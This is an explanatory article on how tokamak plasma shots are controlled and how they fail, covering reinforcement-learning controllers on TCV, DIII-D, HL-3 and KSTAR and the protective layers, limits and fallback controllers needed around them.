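# Supervision and exception handling around learned controllers in tokamaks

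## How a tokamak shot is controlled and how it can fail

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma, usually some form of hydrogen, with magnetic fields. Physicists build tokamaks to study nuclear fusion and, eventually, to make electricity from it. A tokamak runs in experiments called shots (or discharges), which last a second or two on small machines and minutes on a few large ones. During a shot, real-time software called the plasma control system (PCS) reads the machine's measuring instruments and sends commands to its actuators, which are the power supplies of the magnet coils, the heating systems and the gas valves. Most controllers in a PCS are designed using control theory or tuned by hand. Since 2022, physicists on several tokamaks have used neural networks trained by reinforcement learning for part of the control. The software and hardware around such a network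 still have to detect when a shot is going wrong and end it before the plasma damages the machine.

Two magnetic fields hold the ring-shaped plasma. Large coils wrapped around the tube of the ring make the stronger field, which runs the long way round. An electric current through the plasma, from about a hundred thousand to a few million amperes on today's machines, makes a second field that runs the short way round. The combined field lines spiral around the ring, and charged particles follow them instead of flying into the wall. A solenoid in the hole of the ring drives the plasma current, like the primary winding of a transformer with the plasma as the secondary. Other coils form horizontal rings above, below and outside the plasma, and push and pull on it to set its position and shape.

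The current heats the plasma by resistance, but only up to a point. Additional heat comes from microwaves, radio waves and neutral beams, which are streams of fast atoms that can cross the magnetic field because they carry no charge. *Novel aspects of plasma control in ITER* (Humphreys, Ambrosino and colleagues, 2015) describes the design of ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, which has 33 MW of beams, 20 MW of microwaves and 20 MW of radio waves. ITER's PCS takes in data from about 45 diagnostic systems and commands about 20 actuator systems.

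Two quantities are commonly used to describe how close a plasma is to its stability limits. Normalised pressure, or beta_N, is the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure multiplied by aB/I_p (the plasma's minor radius times the field strength, divided by the plasma current), which lets physicists compare machines of different sizes. The edge safety factor, q95, is the number of times a field line goes round the ring the long way for each time it goes round the short way, evaluated on the surface near the plasma's edge that encloses 95% of the poloidal magnetic flux. A plasma tends to be closer to instability when beta_N is high or q95 is low.

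### The phases of a shot

A shot begins with formation. Valves let in a little gas, the solenoid applies a voltage around the ring, the gas ionises and a small current starts to flow. In the ramp-up, the current climbs to its target while the coils stretch the plasma into its intended shape. During the flat top, the current is steady, and operators apply most of the heating and run most of their experiments. In the ramp-down, the PCS lowers the current and heating until the plasma can end harmlessly.

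*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a shot on TCV, a small Swiss tokamak. A classical controller formed the plasma, and a neural network took over at 0.0872 seconds. The network settled the current at 110 kA, raised it to 150 kA, stretched the plasma, shifted it vertically by 10 cm, brought it back and lowered the current to 70 kA for shutdown. All this took about a second. ITER's baseline scenario has the same phases but lasts much longer, with more than 400 seconds of fusion burn and a ramp-down of 80 seconds or more. The ramp-down is also the preferred way to end a shot when something goes wrong, if there is enough time for it.

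### Holding the plasma in place

Experimenters stretch the plasma vertically because an elongated plasma keeps its heat better, but the stretching also makes the plasma's vertical position unstable. Coils above and below the plasma stretch it by attracting it from both ends, and their pulls cancel midway between them. If the plasma drifts slightly upward, it comes nearer the upper coil, which then pulls harder and speeds up the drift. The moving plasma induces currents in the metal vessel wall that push back and slow it, but those currents die away and the drift continues. Without active control, the plasma ends up against the wall.

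How fast this happens depends strongly on the plasma's shape. In the TCV experiments, the growth rate was 150 Hz at an elongation (height over width) of 1.44 and more than 1.4 kHz at 1.9. A displacement therefore grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 7 milliseconds at the lower elongation and every 0.7 milliseconds at the higher one, which is about seven cycles of TCV's 10 kHz control loop. When Degrave and colleagues trained a network to hold only position and current, with no shape target, it produced a low-elongation plasma in which the instability does not occur.

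Even a plasma without such an instability needs feedback. Humphreys and colleagues note that commands fixed in advance are almost never accurate enough, because plasma and machine conditions vary from shot to shot and disturbances push the plasma off course.

Classical tokamak control combines a precomputed, or feedforward, programme with feedback. Before the shot, engineers compute the programme by solving an inverse problem to find the coil currents and voltages that would produce the plasma they want. During the shot, separate feedback loops control vertical position, radial position and plasma current. The loops usually use PID controllers, which take the error e between target and measurement and issue the command K_P·e + K_I·∫e dt + K_D·de/dt. The proportional term reacts to the present error, the integral term removes errors that persist, and the derivative term damps rapid changes.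 Engineers have to tune the loops so that they do not disturb one another.

No instrument measures the plasma's shape directly, so software reconstructs the plasma's equilibrium in real time. It searches for the current distribution that best fits the magnetic measurements while satisfying the balance between magnetic force and plasma pressure (the Grad–Shafranov equation). An outer loop then uses the reconstructed boundary to adjust the precomputed (feedforward) coil currents. This control stack usually works well, but adapting it takes work. A new plasma shape requires new feedforward currents and often new gains, and the underlying models are linear approximations that hold only near the conditions for which engineers derived them.

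Reinforcement learning can replace most of this stack with a single network, the policy, which maps measurements directly to commands. Training takes place in a simulator. At each time step, the policy receives simulated measurements and targets and outputs coil voltages, and the simulator computes the plasma's response. A reward function scores the result between 0 and 1 by its closeness to the targets, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected total reward. Termination conditions end a run early, with a large negative reward, if the simulated plasma crosses a limit, such as one on coil current or the edge safety factor. These limits shape the policy during training but do not provide a separate check on its commands during a shot. Degrave and colleagues ran 5,000 simulators in parallel, typically for one to three days, and varied the plasma's resistivity,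 pressure and current profile between runs so that the policy would work even though they could not know the real conditions exactly. They then compiled the network, which has 266,280 parameters, into code that runs within 50 microseconds. The weights stay fixed during the shot, so the policy responds to sensor measurements but does not learn from them.

### How a shot fails

The most important failure is the disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma's energy and current. In the first stage, the thermal quench, the plasma's heat escapes to the wall. *Aligning Thermal and Current Quenches with a High Density Low-Z Injection* (2025) cites a projection that this will happen within about a millisecond on ITER. The cooled plasma has a much higher electrical resistance, so the current decays in the second stage, the current quench.

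Designers want ITER's current quench to last between 50 and 150 milliseconds. *Fragmentation Analysis of Cryogenic Pellets for Disruption Mitigation* (2022) explains that a faster decay induces eddy currents in the surrounding structures, which puts undesirably large forces on them, while a slower one allows more opportunity for halo currents, which flow partly through the plasma and partly through the vessel. The falling current also produces a strong electric field that can accelerate some electrons to nearly the speed of light. On ITER, a beam of these runaway electrons could carry up to 10 MA and 20 MJ, according to *Modelling of shattered pellet injection experiments on the ASDEX Upgrade tokamak* (2023).

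The one-millisecond figure may be too short for ITER. *Thermal Quench in ITER Locked Mode Disruptions* (2021) argues from theory and simulation that ITER's highly conductive vessel would slow the instability that causes the thermal quench, and that the quench could take tens of milliseconds if the plasma edge is cool enough. A quench that slow would ease the demands on mitigation, which injects gas or frozen pellets to spread a disruption's energy. Nobody can test this prediction on ITER until the machine runs, so it is sensible to design for the more cautious figure of one millisecond.

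In a vertical displacement event (VDE), vertical control is lost and the plasma drifts into the wall. A VDE can cause a disruption or follow from one, since a thermal quench can change the plasma faster than the position loops can respond. On TCV, the growth times above imply that the whole event takes milliseconds. ITER's thick vessel should make it much slower. *Runaway electron generation in ITER mitigated disruptions with improved physics models* (2026) assumes that currents in the wall take about half a second to decay. Artola, Redl and colleagues (2026), in *3D modelling of thermal loads during unmitigated vertical displacement events in ITER*, expect unmitigated VDEs to damage the wall more than any other type of disruption. Most of the energy flows along field lines into narrow patches of wall, and little is spread out by radiation.

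Tearing modes develop more slowly. In a healthy plasma the field lines lie on nested surfaces, like the layers of an onion, and heat crosses slowly from one layer to the next. A tearing mode breaks and rejoins field lines on one of these surfaces, forming a magnetic island that heat leaks across easily. The most harmful islands usually form where a field line closes on itself after two turns the long way around the torus and one turn the short way, and physicists label them 2/1. An island normally rotates with the plasma, at several kilohertz on machines with strong beams. As it grows, it induces currents in the wall that slow it down, until a small imperfection in the magnetic field holds it in place and it becomes a locked mode.

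The best statistics come from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. In *Statistical analysis of m/n = 2/1 locked and quasi-stationary modes*, Sweeney, Choi and colleagues (2016) analyzed about 22,500 of its shots and attributed more than 18% of the disruptions to islands that first rotated and then slowed or locked. In their worked example, instruments detected a rotating island about 1,800 milliseconds into the shot, and it locked about 180 milliseconds later. Among the locked modes that ended in a disruption, the most common survival time was 270 milliseconds, which is long enough for software to change course but too short for a person to judge the situation and act. Some locked modes decay or spin up again harmlessly, and the width of the island was a poor predictor of which ones would disrupt until the last 20 milliseconds. Islands in ITER may lock sooner than once thought. Strait, Barr and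 colleagues, in *Progress in Disruption Prevention for ITER*, report an analysis in which the blanket modules inside the vessel brake the island considerably faster than the vessel wall alone would.

The plasma can still disrupt during the ramp-down that ends a shot. Sweeney and colleagues inspected 100 of the fast DIII-D disruptions by hand and found that 85 occurred during the flat top and 15 during the ramp-down.

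### Four machines, and what a disruption costs them

Most published work on learned control and its supervision concerns three operating tokamaks. Engineers have had to plan the protective layers in most detail for ITER.

| Machine | Location | Major radius (centre of ring to centre of plasma) | Plasma current |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCV | Lausanne, Switzerland | 0.88 m | up to about 1 MA; 0.15 MA in the shot described above |
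| DIII-D | San Diego, United States | about 1.7 m | typically 1 to 2 MA |
| KSTAR | Daejeon, South Korea | 1.8 m | designed for 2 MA |
| ITER | Saint-Paul-lez-Durance, France | 6.2 m | designed for 15 MA |

ITER was originally due to make its first plasma in 2018 but has yet to make one. Under the current plan, described in US ITER's *ITER and the Fusion Ecosystem* (2026), research operations start in 2034, nuclear operations in 2035, and full-power operation with deuterium and tritium in 2039 or later. Assembly is about six months ahead of that plan. On 27 November 2026, the ITER Organization announced that it had installed the seventh of nine sections of the machine's core and expected to place the last two in the second quarter of 2027, according to *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. *Fusion research in a Deuterium-Tritium tokamak* (2025), however, expects no deuterium-tritium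 plasma before late 2041 or 2042.

A disruption on TCV mostly means a lost shot, but on ITER it could mean a long repair because the plasma stores far more energy. The magnetic energy of the plasma current is ½LI², where L is the plasma's inductance, which grows roughly in proportion to the size of the ring. ITER at 15 MA has a hundred times the current of the TCV shot above and seven times the radius, so it stores around 70,000 times the energy. Its wall has only about 50 times the area, so by this rough scaling each square metre would have to absorb over a thousand times as much energy.

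Experiments on JET, a large European tokamak that closed in 2023, show the trend over a much smaller range. Artola and colleagues compare two VDEs there. The one at 1.1 MA caused no melting, but the one at 2.2 MA, which had about four times the magnetic energy and ten times the heat, melted tiles at the top of the vessel and released droplets of beryllium.

Strait and colleagues turn this into numerical limits. ITER might withstand only one or two unmitigated disruptions above 8.4 MA in its lifetime. By the time it reaches full fusion power, at most 1% of shots may disrupt, and the mitigation system must mitigate 95 to 99% of those disruptions. At 99%, that leaves at most one unmitigated disruption in 10,000 shots.

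Those figures predate the 2024 decision to make ITER's wall from tungsten instead of beryllium, which melts far more easily. Simulations by Artola and colleagues find the tungsten wall resilient to the heat of unmitigated VDEs, but they had to assume a wall shape because the final design is unfinished. Tungsten also does not reduce the forces on the vessel. ITER will start with a temporary wall, which *Thermal resilience of the ITER tungsten first wall to runaway electron impact* (2025) describes as a deliberate margin for uncontrolled events while operators work towards full current. The permanent wall will need to survive only a very small number of these events, because operators are expected to have learned to avoid the rest.

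Degrave and colleagues say that training a control policy in simulation to avoid disruption conditions does not ensure that it will avoid disruptions on the machine. For a tokamak that cannot tolerate disruptions, they call for a protective layer during experiments, such as a simpler fallback controller or an interlock, which shuts equipment down when a limit is crossed.

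## What learned controllers command, from coil voltages to planned trajectories

What a protective layer has to do depends on what the network commands. Under direct control, the network sends commands straight to the coil power supplies at least a thousand times a second. Under target setting, the network also runs during the shot, but it outputs targets such as coil currents, and classical loops compute the voltages needed to reach them. Under trajectory design, the network produces a plan before the shot, and the PCS follows it with its usual controllers.

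These arrangements fail in different ways. Under direct control, a bad command reaches the coils within one control cycle, so a protective layer has to monitor voltages and coil currents continuously and have another controller ready to take over. With target setting, the classical loops still hold the plasma's position and can cap the coil currents, so the protective layer mostly has to check that the targets are reasonable. Engineers can test a planned trajectory at length in simulation, but the plan cannot adapt to an unexpected event, so other software has to detect the event and respond.

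### Driving the coils directly

TCV was the first tokamak on which a policy trained by reinforcement learning controlled the whole magnetic configuration. The network that Degrave and colleagues ran there reads 34 wire loops that measure magnetic flux, 38 probes that measure the local field, and the currents in 19 coils. It also receives the targets, including 32 points along the desired plasma boundary, and outputs a voltage for each of the 19 coils. During training the network produces a mean and a spread for every voltage so that its actions vary. On the machine it uses only the mean, so the same inputs always give the same command. Signal processing and logging take up half of each 100-microsecond control cycle, leaving the network 50 microseconds to compute its commands.

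The controller is simpler because it never explicitly computes the plasma's shape. The team reconstructed the shape only after each shot, to evaluate the policy, so a supervisor that checks during the shot whether the plasma is where it should be needs its own reconstruction.

For their basic demonstration, Degrave and colleagues considered 5 kA in plasma current and 2 cm in shape to be reasonable accuracy targets. The root-mean-square errors were within those figures in all of these experiments:

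| Plasma on TCV | Current error | Shape error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic demonstration, 0.1 to 1.0 s | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Elongation of 1.9 | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| ITER-like shape with beam heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| Negative triangularity (the usual D shape reversed) | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| Snowflake (two X-points brought close together) | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

An X-point is where the field running the short way round the ring vanishes and the plasma boundary crosses itself. X-points were harder to control than the boundary as a whole, with position errors of 3.7 cm in the snowflake shot. The reconstruction behind these measurements is accurate to about 1 cm, so differences of a few millimetres between rows mean little.

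The network has no memory, so it cannot respond more strongly to a persistent error, as the integral term of a PID controller does. If the plasma current settles slightly off target, it can stay there. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, added the average current error since the start of control to the network's inputs, which considerably reduced the bias in simulation but does not guarantee that it vanishes. Speaking for Degrave and colleagues in November 2023, Brendan Tracey said that integral control nominally gives zero steady-state error, but that the learned controller does not guarantee this under external disturbances.

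Tracey and colleagues also made the reward stricter by penalizing small shape errors more heavily during training. In simulation this cut the shape error on a simple holding task from 0.35 to 0.18 cm. On TCV the stricter policy did slightly worse, at 0.86 cm against 0.70 cm. The team suspects that the plasma's resistivity was near the edge of the range covered in training. With one shot per policy the difference could also be chance, but both errors were at least twice as large as in simulation. On the snowflake, a stricter reward for X-point accuracy reduced the error on the machine from 3.66 to 1.74 cm, compared with 0.27 cm in simulation. That shot ended early, when vertical oscillations grew and the plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after the policy took over.

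DIII-D is a larger machine, and its standard control system has two loops. In the slower loop, which runs at 4 kHz, software called rtEFIT reconstructs the plasma boundary. An algorithm called isoflux then compares the magnetic flux at chosen points on the target boundary, where the flux should be equal, and PID regulators turn the differences into commands for 18 shaping coils. The faster loop runs at 20 kHz. It estimates the plasma's vertical position from a weighted sum of probe signals and corrects it. The plasma control system (PCS) adds the commands from the two loops and sends the result to the power system.

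In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025; published in *Nuclear Fusion* in January 2026), Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues replaced the whole 4 kHz loop with a network. In each cycle, the network reads the probes, flux loops and coil currents and outputs a number between -10 and +10 for each chopper, a switching device that sets how much of the supply voltage reaches a coil. The choppers respond nonlinearly, so the team had to include a model of them in the training simulator.

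The 20 kHz vertical loop can stay on beneath the network, and the team left it on for the first test. In the next shot, they extended the network's control from 0.5 to 3 seconds, although no training episode had lasted more than one second, and switched the vertical loop off partway through. Control quality did not change for the rest of the shot, so the network could stabilise that plasma without help. However, 4 kHz control may be too slow for a plasma with a faster vertical instability. Keeping the loop on has little downside and lets a classical controller handle the failure that develops fastest.

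The early policies handled differences in pressure poorly. In the 3-second shot, the heating was stronger than in the training reference shot, and the network commanded about 15% less total coil current. The plasma's centre stayed on target, but its outer boundary moved significantly closer to the wall. The training simulations had let the plasma cool during each episode, so the policies had been trained mostly at low pressure. For a second set of policies, Subbotin and colleagues kept the pressure constant within each episode and varied it between episodes. These policies performed much better when the beam power changed or fuel pellets were injected.

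The main statistics cover 11 shots with this second set, all at 1 MA and with the same target shape. For the better-performing policy, the average distance between the actual and target boundary was under 1.2 cm in most cases. Across the second set, the plasma's centre was typically within 0.25 cm of its target horizontally and 0.5 cm vertically. The X-point was within 0.4 cm horizontally but off by about 4 cm vertically, probably because its height depends on how current is distributed near the plasma's edge, which the training did not control. Subbotin and colleagues took these figures from the last 100 milliseconds of each policy's run to exclude transients, so the figures describe how well the network holds a settled plasma. A supervisor would also need to know how far the plasma strays just after a takeover.

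Each policy also works with only one arrangement of the patch panel, which determines how DIII-D's coils connect to their power supplies. The arrangement can change between shots but usually stays the same for a day. A person or a program has to confirm before the shot that the loaded policy matches the panel.

The same group then trained a network to follow changing plasma shapes with some of its sensors missing (Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues, 2026, *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*). They selected 120 shapes from past DIII-D shots and changed the target every quarter of a second during training. At the start of each training episode, they switched off each probe and flux loop with 30% probability. In two shots on DIII-D, with 33 of the 114 sensors unavailable, the network held average shape errors of 2.6 to 3.4 cm while the target changed both within and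 between shots.

Sorokin and colleagues found isoflux more accurate than the network in an independent simulator, with shape errors of 1.9 to 2.7 cm against 3.4 to 4.5 cm. This is unsurprising, because engineers had tuned isoflux for that operating point. The network's advantage is that it tolerates missing sensors without a backup controller or switching logic. So far this covers only sensors known to be missing before the shot, and the team left failures during a shot to future work. Fault detection is still needed for sensors that fail mid-shot or drift without failing.

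A controller that skips reconstruction can lose the reconstruction software's calibration. In one DIII-D shot, the X-point was 6.9 cm from its target, compared with 2.8 cm in the independent simulator. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the tokamak's raw magnetic readings may contain a systematic offset. The reconstruction software has been calibrated to compensate for it, but the network reads the raw signals.

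HL-3, a Chinese tokamak of about DIII-D's size, keeps the reconstruction but uses a second neural network for it. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that received the plasma current and six numbers for shape and position, along with a target for each, and returned voltages for 17 coils every millisecond. The policy learned in a neural-network simulator fitted to 832 earlier shots, which cut training to 22 minutes. In the longest run described, it controlled the plasma for 400 milliseconds, including short transitions at either end. In another run, the researchers lowered the triangularity targets by 0.2 from the values used in training, and within about 90 milliseconds the upper and lower triangularity were 0.131 and 0.423, against targets of 0.128 and 0.396. HL-3's conventional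 PID system, which the policy replaced, controls only position and current, not shape. The policy also depended on the reconstruction network being accurate, and a protective layer that used the same reconstruction would share its errors.

Researchers have also applied reinforcement learning to shape control on EAST, another Chinese tokamak. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 *Nuclear Fusion* paper by Zhang and colleagues on isoflux control on EAST under large transient disturbances.

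### Setting targets for classical loops

The newest neural controller on TCV computes coil currents and leaves the voltages to classical control. Engineers ordinarily solve the inverse problem for these currents before a shot, using a guess at the plasma's internal pressure and current distribution. If they guess wrong, the plasma takes the wrong shape. In *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*, Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026) trained a network to approximate the inverse solver fast enough to run during the shot, using real-time estimates instead of guesses.

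Wang and colleagues trained this controller on solved examples, about 2.2 million of them for the later experiments, rather than by reinforcement learning, and it never interacted with a simulated plasma over time. During the shot, the network takes the target shape and the estimated plasma parameters and outputs the current each shaping coil should carry. One classical loop drives the coils towards those currents, while others control the plasma's radial position, vertical position and total current. The voltage applied to the coils is the sum of these loops' outputs. On test examples, the network's median error was about 18 amperes per coil, and 99% of errors were under about 105 amperes. For comparison, operators at TCV accept measurement errors of a few tens of amperes.

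In two shots where the team added beam heating as a disturbance, the controller kept the plasma's radial position within a few millimetres. In one of them, the overall shape error was about 7 mm after the X-point formed, and most of it appeared to be systematic. The network responds to changes in the plasma's internal parameters but receives no signal for the shape error, so nothing corrects a constant offset. The radial position, which has its own feedback loop, was off by only about 1 mm. The network balanced the two X-points of a more difficult asymmetric shape better than TCV's standard control did, but not as well as an isoflux controller with explicit feedback.

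Wang and colleagues argue that the classical loops separate the network from the hardware and give engineers a place to add machine protection. This seems right, and it is a real advantage over direct control, because an absurd coil-current command goes to a loop that engineers understand and can restrict. But the loops cannot detect whether a reasonable-looking current will produce a good plasma, and the two levels can work against each other if the network changes its commands too quickly. The separation also does not ensure that the controller works with existing protection systems. When the new controller began a deliberate early ramp-down in one shot, TCV's protection system misclassified the falling current as a disruption and disabled hardware, which caused an actual disruption.

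A policy can set targets for heating as well as for the coils. On DIII-D, for example, a policy for avoiding tearing modes chooses the beam power and a target for the plasma's triangularity.

### Designing the trajectory before the shot

In *Feedforward beta control in the KSTAR tokamak by deep reinforcement learning* (2021), Jaemin Seo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to plan KSTAR shots. They trained a policy in a simulator, a neural network fitted to past KSTAR shots, to adjust the settings of a simulated shot and bring beta_N to a requested value. They then programmed these settings into KSTAR as feedforward signals. Degrave and colleagues describe the signals as verified on the machine.

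In a 2022 *Nuclear Fusion* paper, Seo and colleagues extended the method to plan KSTAR shots with targets for several 0D parameters at once. A 0D parameter is a single number that describes the whole plasma, such as its edge safety factor. This time the policy chose the plasma current and boundary shape. Tracey and colleagues classify both KSTAR projects as constructing feedforward trajectories.

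These plans are feedforward, so they do not adjust to what happens during the shot. If the real plasma loses heat faster than the simulated one, beta_N falls short and the plan continues unchanged. Classical loops still regulate the current and shape, so the likely result is poor performance rather than a loss of control. However, a plan that takes the plasma close to a stability limit could still end in a disruption.

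Planning trajectories in advance is especially useful for tokamaks that can tolerate few disruptions. *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs* (2024) argues that a learned policy usually needs some trial and error before it works on real hardware, which makes it unsuitable for direct use on ITER or SPARC (a tokamak being built in the United States) without a long record on existing machines. The paper proposes using the policy as a design assistant instead. The policy generates a library of ramp-down trajectories for different situations, and engineers check them in more accurate simulations before programming them into the machine. The supervisor would then have to choose the right trajectory during a shot.

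Adishchev and colleagues have tried a similar approach for the start of a shot, so far only in simulation. Their policy takes a small EAST plasma, raises its current and density, and forms two X-points, while a conventional controller handles vertical stability throughout. In tests on 1,024 combinations of targets, the policy formed the X-points in 86% of cases and held them to the end in 58%. Above 300 kA, it held them to the end in only 28%, possibly because many of those targets are out of reach without extra heating. They say the policy is good enough for designing shots but not for controlling them in real time. A 42% failure rate would be intolerable on a machine, but at the planning stage each failure wastes only a simulation run, and the pattern of failures gives designers an idea of which shots are feasible.

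### Learned limits and enforced limits

All these controllers have to respect the limits of the hardware. Engineers can penalise violations during training, so that the network learns to avoid them, or write code that checks or alters the commands while the controller runs.

Degrave and colleagues report, for example, that their policies learned to stay within TCV's coil current limits, which were among the termination conditions used in training. They also used rewards to address a problem with the power supplies. When the current in a coil changes direction and the controller requests too little voltage, the supply can get "stuck" and deliver no current for an extended period. The team added a reward term that discouraged currents near zero, and the policy learned to raise the voltage when reversing a current. This carried the current through zero quickly and avoided the problem on the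 machine.

A learned limit like this is a tendency of the network that nothing checks separately during the shot, and it may not hold. Training maximises expected total reward. A violation with penalty C and probability p lowers that reward by pC, which a policy can make up for with better tracking elsewhere. A larger C makes this trade less worthwhile, but training samples only some of the possible situations and does not find a perfect optimum. The simulator also differs from the machine, so a policy that never exceeded a limit in simulation may exceed it with a plasma whose resistivity or pressure falls outside the training range. The DIII-D boundary that moved towards the wall shows how such a mismatch can displace a plasma.

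A learned policy can violate its limits even when its environment has not changed. In *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs*, the user can tighten the constraints after training. Under stricter constraints, the policy mostly complied but slightly exceeded the limit on internal inductance, which measures how concentrated the current is towards the plasma's centre. This is easy to catch and fix in a trajectory on a computer, but if the policy had been controlling the tokamak directly, a real plasma would have exceeded the limit.

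On HL-3, Wu and colleagues clip each coil's voltage command so that it changes by no more than 20 volts per millisecond, whatever the network outputs. The power supplies also allow each coil current to cross zero only once. For this limit, the team relied on a penalty in training, based on the coil currents their simulator predicted. If those predictions are wrong, the policy could drive a current across zero a second time.

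Limiting a voltage step takes one comparison with the previous command, while preventing a second zero crossing means anticipating where the current will go and finding other voltages that still hold the plasma. That is probably why the team enforced the first limit and trained for the second. Adishchev and colleagues made a similar division in their EAST simulations. They built the coils' rated current of 12.5 kA and the maximum change per step into the set of actions available to the policy, but used rewards and early termination to keep the currents in the solenoid's coils from drifting too far apart.

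Enforced limits have their own weaknesses. HL-3's clip restricts how quickly a voltage changes, but a moderate voltage held for long enough can still drive a coil current too high, so the current needs a separate check. Clipping also changes the policy's command, so if the policy requests a large correction to a drifting plasma, the clipped command protects the power supply but may be too weak to stop the drift.

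To prevent stuck power supplies on TCV, an enforced limit would need a rule that detects an approaching reversal and imposes a minimum voltage, while the other coils compensate for the effect on the plasma. Training the policy to do this was much easier. If a supply still sticks, the policy receives measurements of a coil current that does not respond, but it cannot report a fault. Separate software has to detect the fault by comparing the measured current with the command.

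## Tearing-mode avoidance inside the DIII-D control system

Software can often predict a tearing mode a few hundred milliseconds before it starts, which leaves time to change the plasma's heating or shape. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to make those changes on DIII-D by setting targets for classical controllers.

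The team tested the controller in plasmas resembling ITER's baseline scenario, with q95 near 3 and little torque from the beams. At low q95, the surface where 2/1 islands form is close to the wall, and islands lock easily when the plasma rotates slowly. Many such shots on DIII-D end in a disruption.

### From five profiles to eight beams

The policy takes five profiles as input: electron density, electron temperature, ion rotation, safety factor and pressure. Each profile describes how a quantity varies from the plasma's centre to its edge. The available measurement channels differ from shot to shot, so software first fits every profile to the same 33 points. The policy uses the resulting 165 numbers to compute the total beam power and the triangularity of the plasma's upper half (how pointed the D shape is there). The team kept the lower triangularity fixed because it affects where the plasma's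 exhaust meets the inner wall.

DIII-D's existing control system turns these two numbers into hardware commands. Its shape controller works out the coil currents for the requested boundary. Its beam controller switches eight beams on and off rapidly to give the requested average power. Because the beams point in different directions, the controller can pick a combination that keeps the torque at or below 1 Nm. The control system also holds q95 near 3. The policy has no control over plasma current, elongation or torque, because changing any of them could move the plasma out of the ITER-like regime.

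### Tearability and the reward

Tearability, T, is the predicted likelihood, between 0 and 1, of a tearing mode 25 milliseconds ahead. A neural network predicts both T and beta_N from the current profiles and a proposed set of actuator values. Seo, Conlin and colleagues trained this network on 8,505 DIII-D shots in *Multimodal Prediction of Tearing Instabilities in a Tokamak*. On unseen data, it ranked a randomly chosen unstable moment above a randomly chosen stable one about 90% of the time.

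T probably overstates the chance of a tearing mode, and a T of 0.5 does not mean an even chance. Unstable moments are rare in the data, so the team oversampled them until they were as common in training as stable ones. A tearing mode also usually needs a seed, a magnetic disturbance from some other event in the plasma. In shot 193211, T was close to 1 from about 2.5 seconds, but the mode did not start until about 3.8 seconds.

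The policy learned from this reward, where k is a threshold that the team chose before training:

R = beta_N if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise.

Both beta_N and T are the values predicted for 25 milliseconds after the policy's action. Take two invented plasma states, one with beta_N = 1.9 and T = 0.4, the other with more pressure and more risk:

| Threshold k | Reward at beta_N = 1.9, T = 0.4 | Reward at beta_N = 2.2, T = 0.6 |
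| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

At k = 0.5, moving to the higher-pressure state raises beta_N by 0.3 but lowers the reward by 2.0, because it crosses the threshold. At k = 0.7, the same move raises the reward. At k = 0.2, both states are over the threshold, where the reward does not depend on beta_N and only a lower T improves it.

Each training step started from profiles picked at random from past shots. The policy chose a beam power and a triangularity, the training algorithm added noise so that the policy would explore, and the network predicted the result. Seo and colleagues later checked the policy on 1,000 samples from the database. Its commands lowered the predicted T in 98.6% of cases where T was above 0.5, and raised the predicted beta_N in 90.7% of cases where T was below 0.5. But the predictions came from the same network used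 to train the policy, so the check mostly confirms that the policy learned its reward.

### Five shots at DIII-D

Seo and colleagues compare two shots under classical control with three under policies trained at different thresholds:

| Shot | Control | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 193266 | Classical, beta_N target 1.7 | Stable |
| 193273 | Classical, beta_N target 2.3 | Tearing mode at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
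| 193277 | Policy, k = 0.2 | Tearing mode at 5.5 s, then disruption |
| 193280 | Policy, k = 0.5 | Reached the planned end of the flat top |
| 193281 | Policy, k = 0.7 | Reached the planned end of the flat top |

Shot 193266 was a conservative reference, run at a pressure where the plasma is stable without special control. Shot 193273 had a higher pressure target, which took the plasma past its stability limit. Analysis after the shot showed that the network could have predicted the tearing mode 200 milliseconds in advance.

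In shot 193280, the policy adjusted power and shape throughout, and the estimated tearability stayed just below 0.5 until the end. Beta_N integrated over the shot was higher than in the conservative reference. The tearability estimate again comes from the network used in training, but *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers* (Rothstein, Seo and colleagues) reports independent evidence from the magnetic sensors, which showed no tearing modes in the controlled shot.

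The k = 0.7 policy raised beta_N faster in the first part of discharge 193281. Tearability then climbed to about 0.7 at 3.5 seconds and did not come down. The plasma survived but spent the rest of the flat top in a state the k = 0.5 policy would have avoided.

One shot per threshold is not enough to establish that 0.5 is the best setting. Two earlier shots in similar plasmas, 193207 and 193208, had almost identical programming, but only 193207 developed a tearing mode and disrupted. The session as a whole does support the policy, since nearly all the shots run before the policy took over disrupted, and only two did afterwards. Those two were 193277 and 193282, and 193282 had lost control of its plasma current for an unrelated reason.

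### Why shot 193277 disrupted

The k = 0.2 policy kept tearability under 0.2 until 5 seconds into the shot, often by commanding less beam power, but tearability then rose. The network's prediction, reconstructed after the shot, gave about 300 milliseconds of warning before the disruption. The policy commanded a further cut in beam power, but the power was already at a lower bound and did not fall.

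Operators had set the bound to keep the plasma in H-mode, a state of good confinement that a tokamak plasma enters when heated enough. With too little heating, it falls back into L-mode, where confinement is worse. The bound was outside the policy, and the team had not included it in training. Seo and colleagues conclude that interference from the bound caused the failure. They also call k = 0.2 overly conservative and say the threshold needs to be chosen well.

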